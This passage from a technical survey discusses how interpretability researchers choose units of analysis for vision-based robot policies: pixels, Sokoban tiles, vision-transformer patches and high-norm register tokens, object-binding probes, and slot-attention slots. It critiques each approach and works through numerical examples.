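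Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but not for confirming them. A map can be more reliable when the suspicious feature never moves. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* added "hint pixels" encoding an expert's preferred action to the top of each frame and trained agents that could exploit them. Saliency videos helped non-experts spot these agents. Because the hints stayed in one place, showing that an agent used the top of the screen came close to showing that it used the hints.

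### A masking score for robot policies

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, introduced the Interventional Significance Score for VLAs. Its formal definition replaces the vector for one image patch with an average patch vector and measures how far the policy's probability distribution over actions moves. Doing this for every patch would be slow, so in practice the researchers blur random cells of a coarse 7 by 7 grid in the camera images. After $N$ random masks, the score of cell $i$ is

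$$S_i=\frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-m_{ik})\,\lVert \hat a_k-a^*\rVert^2$$

Here $m_{ik}$ is 1 if mask $k$ leaves the cell sharp and 0 if it blurs the cell, and $p$ is the probability that a cell stays sharp. The policy's action is $a^*$ on the original images and $\hat a_k$ on the masked ones.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many random draws. However, it estimates the average change in action over all masks that blur cell $i$, including changes that other blurred cells cause. Suppose that an image has two cells. Blurring the first always changes the action by 1, and blurring the second does nothing. If $p$ is 0.3, the first cell scores 1. The second scores 0.7, because 70% of the masks that blur it also blur the first. The ranking is right, but the second cell's high score does not mean that the policy uses it. The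 paper that introduced the method recommends using the score to rank regions, which avoids this problem.

Zhang and colleagues used 100 masks and set $p$ to 0.3. In their formulas, $p$ is the chance of keeping a cell, but elsewhere they call it the masking ratio, so it is unclear whether a typical mask blurred 70% or 30% of the image.

The method also assumes that the squared distance between two actions reflects the change in the policy's probability distribution. This holds if the possible actions form a single bell-shaped cluster with a fixed spread. It can fail when a robot could pass an obstacle on either side, because a blur might switch the chosen action from left to right even though the probability of each has barely changed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Policies such as π0.5 must also start from the same random numbers in both runs, as in activation patching.

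A second measure, the nuisance mass ratio, reduces each map to one number. The simulator labels every pixel as robot, task-relevant object or its support, or "nuisance", which covers the background and distracting objects. The ratio is the share of the highest-scoring pixels that are labeled nuisance. If 30 of the top 100 pixels show the wall and the rest show the robot, the ratio is 0.3.

The researchers trained π0.5 on 18 simulated tasks and tested it on those and 23 new ones, with 25 trials per task for each of five random seeds. It succeeded in about 59% of trials on the familiar tasks and 24% on the new ones. Tasks with a higher nuisance ratio tended to have lower success rates. The correlation was strongest, at −0.77, when the ratio counted the top 10% of pixels, one of five cut-offs the researchers tried.

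This correlation combines training tasks and new tasks, so part of it, though probably not all, could reflect the difference between the two groups. In the published success rates, whether a task was in the training set has a correlation of only about 0.49 with success. Success also varied widely within each group. The policy never succeeded in putting a ring on a square peg, which was a training task, but it removed a USB stick from a computer in 98.4% of trials without having trained on that task.

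All the points come from one policy, however, so they do not show that the ratio can identify the better of two policies. Tasks also differ in how much of the image is background. If the objects are small, more of the top pixels will show background by chance, and the objects may be harder to grasp. Comparing the ratio with the background's share of the image would help to show whether object size explains the pattern in these points.

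Zhang and colleagues also disturbed the nuisance areas and checked whether the map changed more when the action changed more. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for their score and 0.49 to 0.64 for attention-based maps. This comparison gives their score an advantage because they calculate it from changes in action, and one of the three disturbances used the same kind of blurred grid as their score.

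The ratio also depends on the camera. In a jar-closing task with deliberately disturbed images, it was 0.02 to 0.15 for the wrist camera and 0.24 to 0.56 for the front camera. Computing one map takes 5.18 seconds, about 66 times as long as choosing an action, so the method is suited to analysing recordings but not to monitoring a robot as it moves.

### Whether masking regions meets the objection

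Blurring a grid cell is still a distortion in Atrey and colleagues' terms. The nuisance ratio partly avoids their criticism by supporting a more modest claim, that a policy responds to changes in the background. A researcher can make this claim without knowing what the background represents to the policy. But a policy disrupted by a blurred patch of wall might still work well with different wallpaper. Rendering the scene with new wallpaper would test this directly.

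A high score for the cup's region could reflect the cup's appearance or its usual place, and a researcher can separate the two only by moving the cup. The Breakout maps have the same weakness.

*See like a Robot* (2026) studies a VLA that receives pointmaps, which are images whose pixels store the three-dimensional coordinates of the surfaces they show. Masking the target object and the robot lowered the policy's success on eight pick-and-place tasks. The policy still succeeded 51.5% of the time in a control that moved the same mask to an irrelevant place, and 52.5% of the time in one that masked an equal number of scattered pixels. The drop therefore came from losing those particular regions, not from the number of pixels masked.

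The effect of masking a region also depends on what replaces it, since a grey gripper, a blurred gripper and no gripper are all different inputs. *VLA-Trace* (2026) masks the target object, the gripper, the robot's body and the background in separate tests, and interprets each drop in performance in light of both the region and its replacement.

Researchers can avoid distorted images by changing the scene itself and letting the camera record it. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) tests whether VLAs ignore an unusual instruction and carry out the task they learned in similar surroundings. It removes the objects that belonged to the learned task and finds that these objects had been drawing the policies toward the familiar behaviour. Removing an object also clears space and changes the layout, so this can also be a fat-hand intervention.

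A region's score can be accurate without reflecting what the region shows. The gradient-based maps in *GRAF-VLA* (2026) highlight corners of the image that are irrelevant to the task. The paper attributes this to vision transformers, which are known to store information about the whole image in patches with little content of their own.

A change in action may also have no effect on the outcome, since a robot can take a slightly different path to the same cup. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) replaced parts of the input and let a simulated robot continue to the end of the task. Scores based on final success more faithfully identified the information the task required than scores based on the immediate change in action, which is what the Interventional Significance Score measures.

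### Why circuits in image networks run between channels

Objects move, so pixel positions are as hard to align across examples as image patches are. The same position may show a cup in one example and the table in another, so a circuit between fixed positions would mix results about the two, whichever substitute image the researcher used for patching.

Another unit, in convolutional networks, is the channel, a map of how strongly one pattern appears at each place in the image. A convolutional layer produces a channel by sliding a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image and performing the same calculation at each position. If a channel responds to vertical edges, it does so everywhere in every image, and a position within the channel shows only where the edge is. Researchers therefore often describe these networks as circuits between channels, with the kernels as the connections.

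A channel detects the same pattern across images but does not distinguish between individual objects that share that pattern. Two cups on a table activate the same channels, so a circuit between channels does not by itself show which cup the robot will pick up.

Location can also become important again in later layers. Atari networks typically pass the channels to fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every position. This could explain the Breakout result, because a tunnel that moves sideways activates the same channels in a new place, where the later layers may weight them differently.

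### Sokoban, where a pixel is a tile

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) trained a network on 10 by 10 images in which each pixel is one tile of the maze, so a single brown pixel is an entire box. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) used an 8 by 8 grid, with seven numbers encoding the contents of each square.

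Both groups studied a convolutional network that runs its three layers three times before every move. Each layer has 32 channels and the same height and width as the board. Every square therefore has its own input cell and its own vector in each layer, much as a token does in a language model. Bush and colleagues chose not to use saliency maps, citing Atrey and colleagues on how subjective interpreting such maps can be.

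The grid let Bush and colleagues define concepts for single squares, such as the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does. They trained linear probes to read these concepts from the 32 numbers at one square. Giving the probes the surrounding 3 by 3 block of squares barely improved them, which indicates that the network stores each part of its plan at the square it concerns. Ordinary camera images have no clear equivalent of these squares.

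The researchers also edited the agent's plan at chosen squares. In 200 specially designed levels, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and it normally took the short one. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never step here" to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited, compared with 28% to 34% when they added random vectors of similar size. Similar edits to a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of cases.

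Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the network's plan without probes. Of its 96 channels, 59 represent future paths. If a channel for pushing boxes right is active at a square, the network plans to push a box right from there. Erasing the stored contents of these 59 channels at each step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

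Because neighbouring cells are neighbouring squares, the kernels between these channels can be read directly as moves. One kernel uses activity in a "push right" channel to increase that channel's activity one square to the right, where the box would land. Some kernels work backward from the target, and others turn a path by passing activity to a channel for a different direction. The kernels for continuing straight have larger weights than those for turning, so the network tends to turn only when it cannot go straight.

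Taufeeque and colleagues also traced how the network abandons a bad plan. Walls produce negative activity, which the same kernels carry back along the path until the dead-end route disappears from the plan. In one level, the researchers forced the activity at a wall to be positive, and the network planned a route through it. If two routes are equally good, connections between the channels for different directions let the route with slightly stronger activity suppress the other. When the researchers removed the connections between "push down" and "push right" in one such level, both routes stayed active.

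This circuit describes the network's weights, which are the same at every square and for every puzzle, whereas a circuit found by patching one pair of inputs may not apply to others. The researchers had trained the network only on 10 by 10 boards, but they used the circuit to make it solve a 40 by 40 level. They multiplied the path-extending kernels by 1.4 and replaced the final layers, which have separate weights for each position and so fit only one board size.

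The finer description also changed one earlier conclusion. The 2024 study had found, with low confidence, no sign that the network compares several plans before choosing one, but the channels and kernels show competing routes and a mechanism that selects between them.

Even in Sokoban, input cells do not match internal positions perfectly. Many channels are displaced from the board by one or two squares, and the researchers had to estimate and correct each displacement to align the maps. They could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They analysed one network in detail, though they found the main mechanisms in four others.

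A fixed camera above a table comes closest to a Sokoban board, since each pixel shows the same spot unless the arm or a tall object blocks the view. But a cup covers many pixels, and its position and movements don't have to line up with the pixel grid. With a camera on the robot's wrist, each pixel shows a different spot whenever the wrist moves.

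## Patches as units

A vision transformer keeps a separate vector for each image patch at every layer, so a researcher can copy one patch's activations from one run into another, much as they would for a token in a sentence. An object in a camera image may span many patches and completely fill only a few of them, whereas each square in Sokoban held a whole object or nothing.

### From image to patch vectors

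Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the standard design. If an image is $H$ pixels high and $W$ wide, and each patch is $P$ pixels wide, the number of patches is

$$N=\frac{HW}{P^2}$$

In the earlier example of a 224 by 224 image, the 256 patches form 16 rows of 16, and each contains 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values. The network lists these values in a row $x_i$, multiplies the row by a learned matrix $E$, and adds a learned vector $p_i$ for the patch's position:

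$$z_i=x_iE+p_i$$

The matrix is the same for every patch, so two identical patches differ only in their position vectors. Before training, the position vectors contain no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn the layout of the grid. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also added a class token, an extra vector that belongs to no patch. Its final state summarises the whole image.

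Robot policies often use encoders of this kind. *EgoLAP* (2026) describes a policy that receives 256 patch vectors from each of up to three cameras. Other designs combine patch vectors before the final output, so each position no longer matches a single patch. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes how InternVL3.5 merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one before its language model receives them. Some versions of the robot model in *DINO-WAM* (2026) average the patch vectors down to 16 per camera. If those 16 form a four-by-four grid, each covers a quarter of the image's width, which is more than most tabletop objects do.

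*ActPrune* (2026) uses the robot's previous actions to select which patches to compress, so the available units can change from one moment to the next. Patches are easier to study as units in the VLA from *CogACT2* because its action module receives every visual vector.

### A mug on the grid

In an image divided into patches 14 pixels square, a mug that fills a 40-pixel square touches 9, 12 or 16 patches, depending on its position. It spans three columns of patches if its left edge falls on one of the first three pixel columns of a patch, and four otherwise. The same rule applies vertically. If every position is equally likely, the mug touches 16 patches about 62% of the time and 9 about 5% of the time.

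Moving the mug one pixel to the right and one pixel down can increase the number of patches it overlaps from 9 to 16. The seven new patches then contain only a sliver of mug, and one of them contains a single mug pixel. Whenever the mug overlaps 16 patches, only four contain nothing but mug, and the other 12 contain both mug and table.

Like a token, a patch is a useful unit because it has a position with its own activations, and because the researcher doesn't choose its boundaries. But patches have no vocabulary. Each has 588 colour values, so an exact patch is unlikely to recur in real camera images. A patch's meaning also depends on context, since a plain blue patch might belong to a mug, a wall or a sleeve.

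A patch also usually has no valid substitute. Replacing one patch of a mug with a patch from another photograph leaves a square that doesn't match the rest of the mug. Replacing all 16 of the mug's patches with bare table works only if the lighting, the texture and the mug's shadow match.

### Patches that store information about the whole image

Copying the vector at the mug's position tells us about the mug only if the vector still describes that part of the image. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that some vectors largely stop doing so. In the largest version of DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without labels, about 2% of patch vectors had a norm, or length, roughly ten times that of the others. These high-norm vectors emerged around layer 15 of 40, mainly on plain background patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

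The researchers trained linear probes to recover different facts from a single patch vector:

| What the probe had to identify | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|
| The patch's position in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| The type of aircraft in the image | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| The type of car in the image | 10.8% | 85.2% |
| The image's class in ImageNet | 65.8% | 69.0% |

A background patch with a high-norm vector could therefore identify an aircraft elsewhere in the picture much better than an ordinary patch. The high-norm vectors were also worse than ordinary ones for reconstructing the patch's own pixels. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large networks learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their positions to store information about the whole image.

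The high-norm patches disappeared when the network was trained with a few registers, extra vectors that belong to no part of the image and that the network discards at the end. A single register was enough to remove the visible artefacts. With DINOv2, the success rate of a method that finds objects from patch vectors rose from 35.3% to 55.4% on one benchmark. With OpenCLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions, the rate fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

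*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) confirmed Darcet and colleagues' main results for the largest DINOv2 but found that several do not generalise. Darcet and colleagues had seen high-norm patches only in the three largest sizes of DINOv2, whereas the new study also found them in small versions of other encoders. A patch can also receive a lot of attention from the class token without having a high norm. In PVT, an encoder that lowers the image resolution in stages, a probe recovered the position of high-norm patches with 100% accuracy, the reverse of the original finding. However, a probe could also reach that score if the high norms always occurred in the same place, so the result doesn't prove that these vectors store detailed spatial information.

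Removing the high norms also doesn't make the remaining patches a reliable guide to the output. Researchers often map the class token's last-layer attention to each patch and treat the map as an attribution. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested this practice in DINOv2 models with registers. They recomputed the final attention output with the class token reading only from patches, and then only from registers. The patches alone nearly reproduced the full output in the two smaller models, but in the largest model the registers reproduced it more closely than the patches did.

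Although the attention map for one image looked clean, the patches' contribution had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the full attention output, meaning the two pointed in unrelated directions. Lappe and Giese note that not every image shows such a large discrepancy.

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, ranked patches by how similar their final vectors were to the class token's. The most similar patch lay inside the main object's bounding box in only 42.7% of images, and adding registers barely changed this (41.5%). They then removed patches from the input image. Removing more than half of them, starting with the most similar, did not reduce accuracy, but removing the least similar patches reduced it sharply. Accuracy depended on the object's pixels, even though the vectors most similar to the class token's were often in the background.

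### How the high-norm patches form

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced the high norms in OpenCLIP to about ten neurons. The researchers could move the high norms to any patch, or to an extra vector outside the image, by changing where these neurons were active. Switching the neurons off reduced the model's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%. The network therefore depends on the stored values, but not on where in the image they are stored.

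Jiang and colleagues also moved the high norms onto the patches showing misleading words in a picture. This improved the model's resistance to such words by 43%, which supports the view that a high-norm patch loses much of its own content.

In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) studied an earlier step in DINOv2-Large. They selected background patches that received more attention from the final class token than any object patch did. These patches began to read heavily from the class token around layers 13 to 15. Their norms rose sharply from about layer 17, and the class token began to concentrate its attention on them around layers 18 to 20.

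To test whether reading from the class token caused the high norms, Ma and colleagues limited how much attention any patch could give that token. Blocking this attention completely reduced the average norm of the selected patches by 76.3%, from 523 to 124, while the average for ordinary background patches fell only from 54 to 49. Partial limits gave intermediate results. This is strong evidence that reading from the class token contributes to the high norms. But even with the complete block, the selected patches had norms about two and a half times those of ordinary background patches, so it is probably not the only cause.

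In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about what the high-norm vectors contain. They broke the vectors into simpler features and found mostly background and texture. Removing the strongest of these features barely changed the network's later representations. However, they used the smallest DINOv2, in which Darcet's and Baxevanakis's groups had both found no real high-norm outliers. They selected the 2.37% of patches with the largest norms. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the patches that store global information in larger models.

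All these experiments used image encoders on their own. Many policies receive the patch vectors directly, so a high-norm vector from an empty part of the table could enter the policy alongside the vectors for the mug. Copying that vector between two runs might then transfer information about the whole scene. A researcher can check a policy's encoder for unusual norms before copying its vectors between runs, but Shi and colleagues' work suggests that finding none does not rule out this problem.

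### Counting shapes, layer by layer

An ordinary patch can also come to represent more than its own content. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tracked this change in a 12-layer vision transformer trained to count one to ten black shapes, each either a square that filled one patch or a rectangle that filled three. The model counted the shapes correctly in every test image.

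In one pair of images, the first showed a square and a rectangle, and the second showed only the square. The researchers copied activations from one run to the other, one layer at a time. In early layers, copying the rectangle's patches into the one-shape run changed the answer from one to two. Copying the empty patches from the same location into the two-shape run changed it from two to one. Both results are expected if each vector describes its own patch.

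In the middle layers, copying the square's vector had the same effect. Copying it from the two-shape run changed the other run's answer to two, and the reverse copy changed the answer to one. The square looked the same in both images, so its vector must have contained information about the rest of the scene. In the final layers, copying the class token's vector changed the answer, but copying either shape's vector did not.

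The information in the middle layers was incomplete. In another example, the first image had four shapes and the second had only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's vectors raised the answer from one to two in some middle layers. Copying the rectangle and one square raised it to three at most, and adding two squares never restored the count of four. Huang and Chang report the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images.

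They also trained probes to read the count from single vectors. Probes on object patches exceeded 90% accuracy only in the final layers, where copying the patches had no effect. Probes on the class token reached that accuracy in the middle layers, before copying the token could change the answer. A researcher relying only on probes would have chosen the wrong layers in both cases.

The shapes fitted the patch grid exactly, which avoided most of the difficulties the mug presents. The researchers knew which patches belonged to each shape, and no patch mixed a shape with its background. Empty patches were also a valid replacement, because every training image contained them. With the mug in its most common alignment, copying all 16 patches also copies some of the table, while copying only the four patches that contain nothing but mug omits half of it.

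Counting is also less demanding than grasping, since the number of shapes doesn't depend on where they are. If a researcher copies a mug's vectors to a new place in the grid, the vectors keep any information they contain about their old position.

### Whether the network groups patches into objects

If a network marks which patches belong together, a researcher could use its own grouping instead of drawing an outline around each object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested for such a signal by training a probe on pairs of patches. Its estimate of the probability that two patches show the same object is

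$$\sigma(x^{\top}Wy+b)$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the patches' vectors, $W$ is a learned matrix, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Attention also compares two vectors by multiplying them through learned matrices, so a signal in this form is one that the network could plausibly use.

With vectors from DINOv2-Large, the probe was correct for 90.2% of pairs. Always answering "different" would have been correct for 72.6%, because most pairs come from different objects. A simple threshold on the distance between the two vectors reached 77.2%. The probe also did better than one that first assigned each patch to a class, such as "car", and then compared the classes.

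The result depended on how the encoder was trained. The best accuracy was 84.2% for an encoder trained on labelled images, 82.9% for CLIP, which learned from captions, and 76.3% for a masked autoencoder, which learned by filling in hidden parts of images. Cutting an image into patches and applying attention is therefore not enough to produce a strong grouping signal.

The signal also changed with depth. Li and colleagues made a test image with two identical red cars, a third red car of another make, and a red boat. In the middle layers, DINOv2-Large increasingly separated the individual objects. Later layers grouped all the cars together, and the patches' coordinates became harder to recover there. The researchers suggest that the network uses position to tell similar objects apart and then discards it.

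To test whether the signal matters, they used the probe to isolate the part of each vector that carries it, then shuffled that part among the patches at layer 18. They trained new classifiers to outline individual objects from the altered vectors, and the overlap with the true outlines fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. Replacing the isolated part with its average over each real object raised the overlap to 37.0%. Shuffling also increased the DINO training loss from 0.618 to 0.675.

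These results show that the isolated part contains useful information, but shuffling any equally large part of the vectors might also reduce performance. Comparing the two shuffles would show how much of the loss is specific to grouping. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between grouping and performance on later tasks. In two middle layers, the correlations between the probe's scores and the network's attention were 0.16 and 0.20, so grouping explains only a small part of where the network attends.

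### Distant patches and identical objects

An average over all pairs can hide where grouping fails. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, used the same kind of probe on pairs from one object and measured how its answer changed with the distance $d$ between the patches. The probability of answering "same object" approximately followed

$$P(\text{same}\mid d)=a\,e^{-d/\lambda}+c$$

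Here $\lambda$ sets how quickly the signal fades, $c$ is the level it approaches at long distances, and $a$ is the size of the part that fades. On one set of photographs, the probability for DINOv3, a newer version of the encoder, fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for those more than 15 patches apart. The fitted $\lambda$ was about 5.5 patches. The fading also appeared in CLIP and with three types of probe, but the size of the drop varied considerably between probes, so the exact range is uncertain.

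Accuracy on patch pairs from the same object fell from 97.5% for objects covering two to four patches to 61.6% for those covering 64 or more. When Singal compared objects of different sizes at the same patch distance, accuracy was similar. Large objects are therefore harder mainly because they contain more distant pairs.

The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points less accurate at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes. This gap remained after Singal matched the pairs for distance or object size, and was about twice the gap for a classifier based only on the vectors' similarity. Singal interprets the constant $c$ as a remaining signal about class. That signal is weak in the example above. The probe was trained on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, so a probability of 0.44 leans only slightly toward "different".

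The fading limits how far a researcher can trust the network's grouping, although some fading is expected, as Singal acknowledges, because nearby patches tend to look alike. The 40-pixel mug is at most four patches across, so its patches are close enough for the signal to be fairly strong. The signal would be less reliable for a robot arm that stretches across the image, or for two identical mugs on a table when the robot has to reach for one of them.

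The probe also grouped an object's parts with the whole, such as a handle with its mug, as readily as it grouped two patches of the whole. This helps a researcher who wants to treat the mug as one unit, but not one who wants to know whether the policy is targeting the handle.

### Attributions, circuits and object masks

A patch grid works well for attributions that alter the input image. Blurring or replacing a patch and rerunning the policy measures how the action depends on that region, wherever the network later stores the information. The resulting map has a resolution of 14 pixels and is subject to the usual problems of choosing a replacement. Attention maps and similarity scores do not measure this dependence, and Shi and colleagues' results show that such a score can favour patches the network doesn't need.

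Researchers can trace a circuit between individual patches for one matched pair of images. The circuit must also include the class token and any registers, because most of the information may pass through them. If the policy later merges its patch vectors, the circuit can follow separate patches only until the merge.

To combine results across scenes, a researcher can label the patches using object masks, which assign every pixel to an object. These labels can serve as a schema for circuit discovery, and the researcher can also use them to compute a single group Shapley value for all of a mug's patches.

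Researchers still have to decide which patches count as part of the mug. Singal labels each patch by majority vote among its pixels, whereas Ma and colleagues count a patch as part of an object if it contains even one of the object's pixels. If the 40-pixel mug starts eight pixels into a patch in both directions, it is assigned four patches under the majority rule and 16 under the one-pixel rule. The majority rule leaves 51% of the mug's area in patches labelled as something else, while just under half of the area that the one-pixel rule labels "mug" is table. Reporting results under both rules would show whether a conclusion depends on the choice.

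Masks also describe only the image, so they may not show what information a vector deeper in the network carries. In the counting model, a mask would correctly label the square in every layer, but by the middle layers the square's vector also affected the count of everything else. A researcher can run a similar test on a robot policy by keeping the mug in place, moving another object that affects the task, and copying only the mug's patch vectors between the two runs. If the action changes, those vectors carry information about more than the mug, and labelling an edge "from the mug" would be misleading at that layer.

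The masks depend on how a person or another program divides the scene into objects, so a single label for the robot arm may join patches that the policy treats separately. Slot attention avoids fixed labels by learning to divide the image among a small set of vectors.

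## Learned object slots as units

Slot attention is a network module that summarises an image in a small set of vectors, called slots. The slots compete for the image's features, and each should come to describe one object. If this works, one vector represents, for example, a cube on a table, and a researcher can score, remove or copy that vector without first outlining the cube in the image. In practice, a slot can hold two objects or only part of one, which limits the questions a researcher can ask.

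### How slot attention works

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Slot Attention module, which takes $N$ feature vectors $x_1,\dots,x_N$, such as the patch vectors of a vision transformer, and produces $K$ slots $s_1,\dots,s_K$.

The starting slots are random draws from one bell-shaped distribution, whose mean and spread the module learns in training. The module then compares every feature with every slot:

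$$M_{ij}=\frac{k(x_i)\cdot q(s_j)}{\sqrt{D}},\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{M_{il}}}$$

Here $k$ and $q$ are learned linear maps into a common $D$-dimensional space, and $a_{ij}$ is the share of feature $i$ that goes to slot $j$. If there are two slots and a patch scores 2 with the first and 0 with the second, the first slot gets 88% of the patch and the second gets 12%.

The slots compete because each feature's shares add up to 1 across them, so a slot can gain a patch only if the others lose it. In ordinary attention, the weights add up to 1 across the features instead, so every slot could concentrate on the same cube.

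Each slot then takes a weighted average of the features:

$$u_j=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{a_{ij}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N}a_{lj}}\,v(x_i)$$

where $v$ is a third learned map. A slot with shares of 0.88, 0.88 and 0.12 in three patches gives them weights of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. A small recurrent network combines $u_j$ with the old slot to produce the new one, and the module repeats the whole procedure, three times in the original experiments. A slot that starts out slightly closer to the cube's features wins more of them, which moves it closer still. Locatello and colleagues found that slots still mixed parts of several objects after the first round but had begun to specialise by the second.

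Training slots requires no object labels. A decoder turns each slot into a picture and a mask, the masks blend the pictures into one image, and training reduces the difference between this image and the original. On images of up to six plain shapes, the masks scored 98.8% for agreement with the true outlines, where 0% is random grouping and 100% is a perfect match. Later versions such as DINOSAUR reconstruct the features of a pretrained encoder instead of the pixels, which works better on photographs.

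For video, Kipf, Elsayed and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video*, start each frame from the slots of the frame before. Their model, SAVi, alternates two steps:

$$\hat S_t=\mathrm{correct}(S_t,x_t),\qquad S_{t+1}=\mathrm{predict}(\hat S_t)$$

SAVi's correction step applies slot attention to the current frame. Its prediction step lets the slots exchange information through self-attention, so the update to one object's slot can depend on another object's movement. On videos of simple shapes, SAVi scored 92.8% on a measure that counts an object as correctly tracked only if it stays in the same slot throughout the video. Slot attention applied to each frame separately scored 7.3%.

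### What a researcher could do with slots

If every slot held one object, the tools used on tokens would mostly work on slots too. Seven slots have only 128 subsets, so a researcher could run the policy on every subset and compute exact Shapley values. A grid of 256 patches has about $10^{77}$ subsets, which is too many to run.

Slots may also provide a baseline for ablation. Locatello and colleagues report that when an image has fewer objects than slots, the extra slots capture only background. Replacing a cube's slot with one of these gives the policy a kind of vector it already received in training.

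Because all slots use the same format, researchers could also replace the slot for a cube in one scene with the slot for a cube from another. Unlike pasting an object onto a patch grid, this leaves no visible seam. The swapped input is most likely to be valid when the cube is lying free on the table. If the gripper is holding the cube, the new slot can contradict the gripper's slot and the joint readings.

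A slot describes several attributes of an object. Locatello and colleagues trained a classifier to predict an object's position, shape, material, colour and size from a single slot. One score for the slot therefore covers all five attributes and does not show which of them the policy used.

Slots also simplify the edges between objects. In the earlier example, where a cup covered 12 patches and a gripper covered 10, one connection between them combined 120 patch-level edges. With slots, it is a single edge, however large the cup appears. *Slot-MPC* (2026), a robot planner built on SAVi, uses self-attention among slots to model how the agent and objects affect one another, and a researcher could trace these connections directly.

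### One slot for the gripper and the cube

Suppose a gripper and a cube lie along a line, and a policy's output is how far the gripper should move to the right. In scene A the gripper is at 20 cm and the cube at 50 cm. In scene B they are at 30 cm and 40 cm. One policy subtracts the gripper's position from the cube's. Another ignores the cube and computes 70 minus twice the gripper's position. A researcher runs both in scene A and copies in slots from scene B:

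| Copied from scene B | Policy that uses the cube | Policy that ignores the cube |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 cm | 30 cm |
| Cube's slot | 20 cm | 30 cm |
| Gripper's slot | 20 cm | 10 cm |
| Both | 10 cm | 10 cm |

Copying one slot at a time distinguishes the two policies. If a single slot holds both gripper and cube, only the first and last rows are possible, and the policies behave identically in both. The researcher can then no longer exchange slots to test whether the policy responds to the cube's position. The edge between gripper and cube also disappears, because any comparison of their positions happens within one vector.

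The researcher can still render a new scene with the cube at 40 cm and the gripper at 20 cm. The first policy will move 20 cm and the second 30 cm. This test answers the question about behaviour, but it would work equally well on a policy without slots and does not show where in the network the comparison happens.

In *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026) inspected the slots of a ten-slot encoder on simulated tabletop tasks. According to a caption, Slot 3 held both the gripper and the object even in an undisturbed scene. When the researchers added distracting objects, features of those objects leaked into the slots for the gripper and the target. They call this slot merging and consider it a main reason slot-based policies fail in clutter.

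### Why slots and objects come apart

Developers have to choose the number of slots. Chapin and colleagues took an encoder trained with ten slots, ran it with between 4 and 20, and trained a new policy for each setting. In familiar scenes, the success rate was 76% with ten slots and fell to about 61% with more. In scenes with distractors, it was 34% with four slots and 60% with twenty. They attribute these results to extra slots separating distractors from the target but also splitting useful objects into pieces. The number of slots that works best for the policy may therefore differ from the number that gives each object its own slot.

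*MetaSlot* (2025) tries to remove the fixed limit on the number of slots by masking slots using learned prototypes. On everyday photographs, with seven slots, masking raised agreement with the true outlines only from 38.2% to 40.3%, far below the 98.8% for plain shapes.

The order of the slots is arbitrary. Locatello and colleagues proved that shuffling the starting slots shuffles the final slots in the same way and changes nothing else. Slot 3 may hold the cube in one scene and the table in the next, so researchers cannot average results for "slot 3" across scenes. They have to match slots by their masks, which is again a schema. They should also use the same random starting slots in any two runs they compare.

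Unstable slots also harm policy performance. *SlotVLA* (Hanyu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) presents a VLA that carries its slots from frame to frame. The model's success rate on one group of tasks was 86% with this temporal consistency and 40% without it.

Slot attention also has no fixed rule for whether a slot represents a mug or only its handle. Kipf and colleagues say that what counts as an object is ambiguous and depends on the task. They let a user give a hint in the first frame, such as a box or a centre point, which can direct a slot to a whole object or to one part. This is useful to researchers who know which unit they want to study, but it means they choose the unit themselves, as with a hand-drawn mask.

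Finally, a slot can contain information about objects outside its mask. The 12% share in the earlier example still enters the second slot's average. The patch vectors may already contain information from elsewhere before slot attention processes them, and in SAVi the slots also exchange information between frames. A clean mask therefore shows where a slot gathered most of its features, but not everything the slot contains. The test described for patches, in which the mug stays put and another object moves, would detect this in slots too.

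### What the identifiability theorems prove

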